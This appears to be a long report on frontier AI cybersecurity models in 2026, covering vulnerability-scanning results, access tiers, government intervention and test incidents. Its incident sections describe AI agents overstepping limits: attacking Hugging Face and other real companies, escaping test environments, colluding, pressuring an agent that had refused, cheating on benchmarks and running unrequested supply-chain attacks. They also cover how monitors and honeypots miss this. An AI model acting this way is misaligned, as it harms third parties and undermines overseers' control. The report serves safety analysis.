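The published results come from two separate efforts. Partners searched their own systems, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

After about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

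Anthropic publishes more detail about its own scans. The May figures come from its update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted the company's running totals on a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
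| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,009 of 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these reports may be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The November figures also include findings by other Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone.

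The 94% confirmation rate in November may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic sends the flaws that look most serious for review first, and the rest may contain more false positives. Some confirmed flaws are already known, or the maintainer doesn't think they are worth fixing.

Fixes are now held up mainly by the time people need to do the work. Reviewers have to reproduce each flaw, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to write and test a patch. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company gave two other reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before details become public, and some maintainers issue patches without announcing them. By November, the first reason was much weaker for flaws reported in the spring.

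Organisations that fix their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's code, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, so defenders could already patch many flaws without Mythos.

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, argued that the backlog was itself a danger. Other researchers using AI will probably find many of the same flaws before Anthropic reports them, and attackers may too. If they do, keeping the list secret protects users only for a while. For example, a flaw in the hospitals' file server could sit in Anthropic's queue for months while somebody else finds it.

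In October, Anthropic published much larger figures for its partners. The partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans had found 5,500 between April and October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the vulnerabilities found, though one patch can fix several flaws.

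ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the partner figures come from a survey with 33 responses, and that organisations classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The programme has about 200 organisations, so this estimate would be roughly right if the others had found as much as those that replied. But the multiplier is a guess, because organisations with impressive results may have been more likely to reply.

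None of these totals measures how many attacks the project prevented. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free regular scans for open-source projects that ask for them, and a programme that sends engineers to help secure the control systems of power grids, water supplies and transport.

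### One model under two names

On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public and gave vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave the example of a student who asks for help finding flaws in a software package. Fable 5 would refuse and Opus 4.8 would reply instead, teiss reports. This may explain how Anthropic could release Fable 5 so soon, because diverting nearly all advanced security requests is much easier than working out which are malicious.

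Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that their scores differ only on tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research, for example, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview once the credits ran out.

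The pairing gives most customers a better general-purpose model that they would otherwise be denied because it can also hack, but it makes preventing misuse depend much more on the safeguards. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, an outsider needed a stolen login or a copy of the weights to use it. With Fable, anyone can open an account, and someone who gets past the filters has the abilities of Mythos.

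### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the order as an export control directive that cited national security authorities.

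The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). It later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with separate government approval. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann (2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*) counts 19 days because he includes the time until access resumed.

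Cyber capability was probably the reason for the order. Mitchell reports that the government's national security concerns related to the models' cybersecurity safeguards, although the order, as Anthropic described it, cited only its legal basis. The government therefore seems to have worried that the safeguards might not keep the models' hacking ability from the wrong people. Some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview during the suspension, according to Techzine, which cites Bloomberg, so the government was apparently willing to let a small group use a powerful hacking model. But wide public access can't have been its only worry, because the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted partners.

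The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and wanted the administration to write down a fixed process. Anthropic wanted that process set out in law. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

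A hospital that relied on Fable 5 to check its code would have lost access without warning, whether it was in Germany or Ohio. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but it affected everyone because the company could not tell which users were foreign.

### Anthropic's three access tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security professionals fewer blocks on the weaker Claude models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Customers can still use those models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. For more than that, they apply for one of three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

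| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

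All three tiers include the Mythos models, but the tier determines what a user may do with the strongest model. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access.

Anthropic asks for stronger evidence at each successive tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with recognised qualifications, and has done testing work recently. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it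 can't do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic also requires applicants to protect their accounts, since a criminal could steal a vetted user's login. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication. It allows only access keys that expire within seven days until 15 December 2026, and no access keys after that. The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to check for misuse, but exempts some organisations. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

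The makers of the hospitals' file server could use Defense Access to confirm that a reported flaw was real. They would need Red Team Access for their own staff to develop exploits. An outside firm testing the server for them would need Red Team Access plus separate approval to work for clients. An independent researcher who found the flaw could confirm it but couldn't get approval to develop the exploit further, because Red Team Access is closed to individuals.

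Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards at each access level on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of 50 attempts per level. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times, the same rate as without any safeguards.

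The safeguards therefore distinguish quite sharply between the public, Defense Access and Red Team Access. But an 8% success rate is still a concern, because someone who gets Defense Access under false pretences can try many times unless Anthropic notices the failed attempts and closes the account. At the Red Team level, the safeguards did nothing to hinder this kind of attack, so protection depends almost entirely on choosing trustworthy users and monitoring them.

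### Google's restricted releases

Google, itself a Glasswing partner, announced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and gave selected cybersecurity partners access before other customers. Business Today also described the initial access as restricted. This is closer to Anthropic's approach in April than to Anthropic's later tiers, because it gives defenders a head start on a model that others will get. How much that helps depends on whether the partners can patch what they find before access widens.

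Google also offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and introduced both in early September. Google's Flash line ranks below its frontier model, whereas Mythos is Anthropic's strongest model class and differs from Fable only in its safeguards.

### Who gets on the list

By choosing the Glasswing partners, Anthropic also decided which companies could use the best tool for finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes create a new centre of power, because access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and smaller rivals outside the programme had to compete without the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services,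 so Anthropic was choosing among its own business partners.

All 11 outside organisations that Anthropic named at launch have their headquarters in the United States, and the company presented the project partly as a way to protect the security of the US and its allies. A European maker of hospital software, for example, had no public way to apply, even if local hospitals relied on its product as much as on Windows.

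Anthropic's best reply is that these companies' software runs almost everywhere. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows or the Linux Foundation's members fix one in Linux, hospitals in every country can install the patch. A few large suppliers can protect far more people than the same number of small ones. The argument is weaker for a bank such as JPMorganChase, whose repairs to its own systems mainly protect the bank and its customers. It also doesn't apply to users of specialised products that no partner maintains, such as the file server.

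Anthropic can also reply that a small group is easier to monitor, which mattered while Anthropic had no safeguards fit for a public release. The reported break-in on launch day weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it, since a longer list would have meant more accounts to steal. Organisations outside the group also benefited somewhat from the open-source scans and donations. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security and made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

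The later expansions dealt with much of the objection. The June group brought in organisations from other countries, though outsiders can't judge how balanced the group was while most of the names are secret. The October tiers went further by replacing invitations with published criteria, which moved Anthropic closer to OpenAI's broader approach based on verified identity. A small company can now see what it has to prove, and can reapply after seven days if Anthropic turns it down.

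Foreign defenders are still at a disadvantage in the highest tier. A Brazilian power grid operator that wants Specialized Access, for example, has to satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. It could still lose that access later, because the June order showed that the US government can cut off foreign users overnight, including partners that Anthropic has already vetted.

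## Security tests that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, AI agents escaped their test environments or found openings that nobody had intended, and they broke into real organisations. A full test of hacking ability gives a capable agent tools, a target and a reason to keep trying. OpenAI runs such tests without the filters used in its products, so their safety depends on the test environment (OpenAI, 2026).

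Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Testers also run these exercises many thousands of times, so even if an agent stays within its limits in 999 runs out of 1,000, it will exceed them in some runs of a large round of testing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case began inside OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately started leaving messages for one another in May, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this at the time. The staff who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how far the problem went, so they fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the hacking tests. Axios'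 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The agents soon got out again, and from 10 July they attacked Hugging Face using stolen or exposed login details and previously unknown flaws. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruders were its own agents, which by then were attacking its internal network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert that day prompted OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion and announced this the next day. It says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

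Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and has since deactivated. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read that ExploitGym rejects a flag unless the agent used the assigned flaw, so they kept looking for a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

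Some agents refused to take part, writing that the activity was unethical. Another stopped because it lacked authorisation, but continued after a fellow agent told it to. An agent's restraint was therefore a weak safeguard when other agents could influence it.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later applied its current monitors to the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved these monitors with hindsight, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack. OpenAI also found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

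METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June or most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

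### Four developers and one outside tester

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into a total of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

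All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber. The Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, so they could reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment. In one test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

The same testing company was involved in incidents at three other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website in a test by Irregular. Meta confirmed its own case the next day, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identified the model and the tester. Google followed on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security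 test* (2026).

| Model in Irregular's tests | Reported consequence | Did it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not reported; it had been unable to end its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from one company and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems; entered a security firm's database | No |
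| Anthropic research model | Broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |
| OpenAI model | Broke into one website | Not reported |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Changed a company's internal systems | Not reported |
| Google's Gemini | Entered the systems of three companies | Yes, according to Google |

These cases show that one mistake at a testing company can affect much of the industry. They are not independent evidence that four developers' models all tend to attack third parties, because a shared supplier's mistakes put the models in similar situations.

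The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google did not regard its incidents as misalignment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems. By Google's reasoning, a developer could keep quiet about any break-in that its model ended on its own. The public learned of the incidents four months later, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

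Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of an exercise. It revised that view after a longer investigation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so researchers restarted it from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

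Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is high for a model that might be connected to the internet by accident.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

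AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access deliberately. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted agents to be able to download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Across 122 runs with seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

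Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The gap is large, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. According to OpenAI, Sol's run relied partly on access that another developer's agent had left exposed.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for the agents, so the activity could continue for three days.

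AISI's own mistakes contributed. It had not told the agents what they could use the internet for, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. Agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions only partly explain this. AISI could not determine whether or when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

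### How testing changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. By 31 August it had resumed them, including those run by outside testers. Any organisation that tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a sealed environment, without internet access by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
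- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake.

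For its own tests, Anthropic built a filter that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards are less dependable. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors of this kind on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's statements that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion.

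OpenAI's changes affected training more. Right after the breach, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and separately held back work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. It now requires stricter isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Even so, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again in late September after further incidents, and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

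AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. These precautions make tests less realistic. A criminal can download a tool or look up an obscure error message, so a model that can do neither may score lower than it would in a real attack. Testers can copy common tools into a sealed test environment, but they can't anticipate everything an attacker might look for. Given what happened in July, a somewhat low score seems acceptable, as long as developers allow for it when they judge a model against a threshold.

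### How often an agent attacks an out-of-scope service

OpenAI based its ExploitGym Honeypot test on the Hugging Face breach. The test measures whether an agent leaves an out-of-scope service alone. GPT-6 Cyber scored 99.93%, which rose to 100% with the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in the released product.

A failure rate of 0.07% would mean about 70 departures in 100,000 runs, compared with about 5,500 at GPT-5.6 Cyber's rate of 5.51%. Developers do work on that scale. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and six of them harmed three organisations. The figure of 70 applies only to runs that offer a similar temptation, and most work doesn't. But one departure can lead to others if the agent leaves behind something that later agents can use.

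The true failure rate could be above zero even with a score of 100%. If a model never fails in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,400 runs, which is close to the smallest number that could produce a score of 99.93%, that limit is about 0.2%, or 200 failures in 100,000 runs.

This arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as in the test. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model may therefore have learned to behave well in that scenario rather than to respect limits in general. The Insider reports that OpenAI still worries that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish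 reliability across settings". Astra never went out of scope in OpenAI's test, but Socket reports that it attempted supply-chain attacks in independent simulations.

Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. A honeypot can't rule out that kind of failure, because a model that is careful when it suspects a trap may still attack real systems that it thinks are simulated.

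### Vetted customers and agents that exceed their authority

AISI and Irregular would pass almost any identity check, and both had the developers' permission to test models with reduced safeguards. Their agents still attacked third parties' systems, so vetting customers does not address this risk.

Suppose the maker of the hospitals' file server has Anthropic's Red Team Access, and one of its engineers tells an agent to break into a test copy of the server. If the copy is offline, the agent might find a real hospital that runs the same software and attack that instead. This could happen even if the engineer did nothing dishonest and Anthropic's checks on the company were correct.

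Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. But customers with the most privileged access do tell models to carry out attacks, and they use versions with fewer safeguards, so their work is much closer to the tests that went wrong. AISI has warned about this "privileged-access" setting, and Anthropic said in August that it was preparing rules for partners that use Mythos 5, similar to those for outside testers.

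The customer therefore has to provide much of the protection by isolating the agent, stating its limits and being ready to stop it. A small software company may take much longer than AISI's three days to notice a problem. The developer can also monitor the agent, and OpenAI added more of this monitoring when it released GPT-6 Cyber. But the developer may see only that an agent is attacking a server, and it can't tell whether that server is the test copy or the hospital's real one unless the customer has told it which machines are in scope.

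## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

Less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide what to do with an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, though OpenAI said Astra had played no part in it. Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the company began releasing it two days after announcing the rating.

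### Four weeks from warning to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 7 August | Published that conclusion, tightened its controls and paused Astra work that did not meet them |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
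| 3 September | Began the release with a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI paused some frontier model work in August for two separate reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Then, because of Astra's test results, it paused any internal activity with the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Work that met them could continue, so OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra. It held back the larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

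### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on tests supervised by its own experts. Most of the benchmarks start from known flaws, which makes them weak evidence for a threshold that concerns unknown ones. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, for example, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

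The expert tests came much closer to the definition of Critical. According to Astra's system card, a human researcher usually steers this kind of work by suggesting where to look and stopping the agent from following dead ends. In these tests, the experts could only watch for safety problems and check the results. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

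One target was a widely used browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that, when the browser opened a web page, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. Another target was a hardened operating-system kernel. Within 12 hours, Astra built an exploit that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

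The definition requires a model to work "without human intervention". The experts intervened once in the browser test, but they were correcting a mistake in their own setup and gave no help with the attack, so this hardly weakens the result.

OpenAI does not appear to have said which of the two Critical conditions Astra met. Its summary of the finding, that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", closely matches the first condition. So does the evidence, since the expert tests covered individual products and the second condition concerns a whole attack from start to finish. Tests on Zero Energy, the simulated network that Mathur describes, later gave better evidence on the second condition.

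The first condition also requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and there is less evidence for this part. OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system. Irregular, the outside tester, also reported previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of these let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so Astra arguably met the definition for a few systems but not for many. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which was safer than risking one that was too low.

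OpenAI had also retired VulnLMP, its long open-ended search of real software, before it rated Astra. It had listed VulnLMP as its evidence on whether GPT-5.6 reached the Critical threshold, but relied on the benchmarks and expert tests for Astra. This makes the two models' ratings harder to compare, although Astra did much better than Sol on most of the tests given to both.

### Who approved the release

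The chief executive or a designee had the final decision, but OpenAI says only that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI does not appear to have published the recommendation, named who made the determination, or said whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed either one. The advisory group presumably supported the release, but it could have attached undisclosed conditions.

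Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Astra also went through the White House's voluntary review and that, according to Sam Altman, officials requested no changes to its safety measures. Officials had other ways to object if Astra had alarmed them, since the government had used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models in June.

OpenAI's system card also contains a rare sign that the Frontier Risk Council, the advisory group the company announced in December 2025, has been active. OpenAI credits the council with feedback on scenarios for the most dangerous biological threats, so it had evidently not abandoned the group. But OpenAI does not mention the council when describing the cyber scenarios for Astra, and there is still no public sign that the council influenced this release.

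### Controls on work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development because the model can do harm before it has any customers. Astra's results on Sandbox Bench illustrate this risk. OpenAI built the test from software similar to what it uses internally to run code, read files and control outgoing network traffic. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and Sol into one. The software's makers had known about only one of the flaws in the test. OpenAI points out that its real systems have further layers of protection around such software, so a single break-in would not have let the model escape. But a company that relies on several layers has to assume that a model like Astra will get through some of them.

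Yeni Şafak also reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. The newspaper treats this as separate from the Hugging Face incident. But this account closely resembles OpenAI's account of the agents that took over a research cluster in July, so the newspaper may have confused the two.

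The controls that OpenAI introduced in August address different dangers. Isolated test environments, with restricted access to networks and tools, limit what the model can reach if it misbehaves. Encryption and tighter limits on access to the saved versions of the model protect against theft, but they do not restrict a model running with permission. For that, OpenAI relies on its internal monitors, which cover every task in which Astra uses tools. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less reliable for monitoring than Sol's, which made Astra harder to monitor.

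OpenAI also added an internal release check. A new version of Astra must pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and then goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI wrote in August that the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra had together made such work more urgent at every stage of training.

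### What customers could use Astra for

On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations, including some in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. Safety was one reason for the delay, but the limited start also gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes a company spokesperson as calling Astra "a very large model". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Altman apologised to users frustrated by the wait.

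The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that the general version can help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but refuses more advanced requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. The maker of the hospitals' file server could ask Astra to review its code, and the review might show that the code doesn't check the length of incoming files. If an engineer then asked for an exploit to show how serious the mistake was, Astra would almost always refuse.

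OpenAI first limited that kind of help to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, so OpenAI was still withholding much of the model's capability from vetted defenders.

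The general version depends on several layers of protection. When OpenAI tried prompts designed to get past the refusals of earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But refusals alone could not protect a Critical model, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one harmful answer.

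OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with its other filters switched off. In the product, one filter detects patterns in the model's internal activity that suggest it is about to write something harmful, then pauses the answer while a second program checks the content. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. OpenAI's automated tests found new ways to get help with exploits from Astra, which the company then tried to block. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. These are good signs, though outsiders had much less time to look for weaknesses before the release than they have had since.

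A separate monitor checks whether the model exceeds its instructions while working for customers, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so harm can occur before it reacts. For some requests from outside developers, OpenAI can issue an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically, because the system cannot link one request to the next.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these checks could also interrupt honest customers' long tasks and work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a developer's task running through OpenAI's API stops.

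### The UK institute's supply-chain test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It found that Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, an intruder plants malicious code in software that the victims then install. An agent that attacked the hospitals' file server this way might plant code in a component that the server uses.

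Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The whole test was simulated, so it harmed no real projects.

OpenAI's own test had given the opposite result. In the version of its ExploitGym Honeypot that OpenAI described on 1 September, Sol tried to attack out-of-scope systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. A developer that looked only at this result would have concluded that Astra was much safer than Sol.

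The two tests' results may differ partly because AISI's percentages count completed attacks. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so it would complete more attacks even if both models attempted them equally often. But this cannot explain why Astra attacked at all in one test when it left the honeypot alone every time in the other. Like GPT-6 Cyber, Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of honeypot without becoming equally careful in other situations.

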